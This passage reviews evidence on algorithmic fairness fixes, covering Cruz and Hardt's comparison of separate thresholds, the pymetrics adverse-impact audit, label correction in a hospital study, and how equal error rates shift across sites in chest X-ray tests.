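Evidence from working systems is much scarcer than evidence from benchmarks. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) trained thousands of models on several datasets of ordinary records. None of the other methods they could test achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than separate thresholds. Hardt had helped to invent the threshold method, and the comparison did not include any system in use.

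The pymetrics audit is the best test of a training constraint in real use. The company had constrained its models to avoid adverse impact, but some positions still showed it. A model that passes a check during development can therefore produce adverse impact among the people who later apply. The constraint may have helped, since there might have been more adverse impact without it.

Correcting the label has stronger support. In the hospital study, a better label removed most of the bias without separate rules for each race. But this result was calculated from past records, and nobody measured whether patients became healthier.

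Error rates that are equal at one site often become unequal at another, as the chest X-ray tests showed. A hospital that adopts another site's separate thresholds may therefore have to set them again for its own patients.
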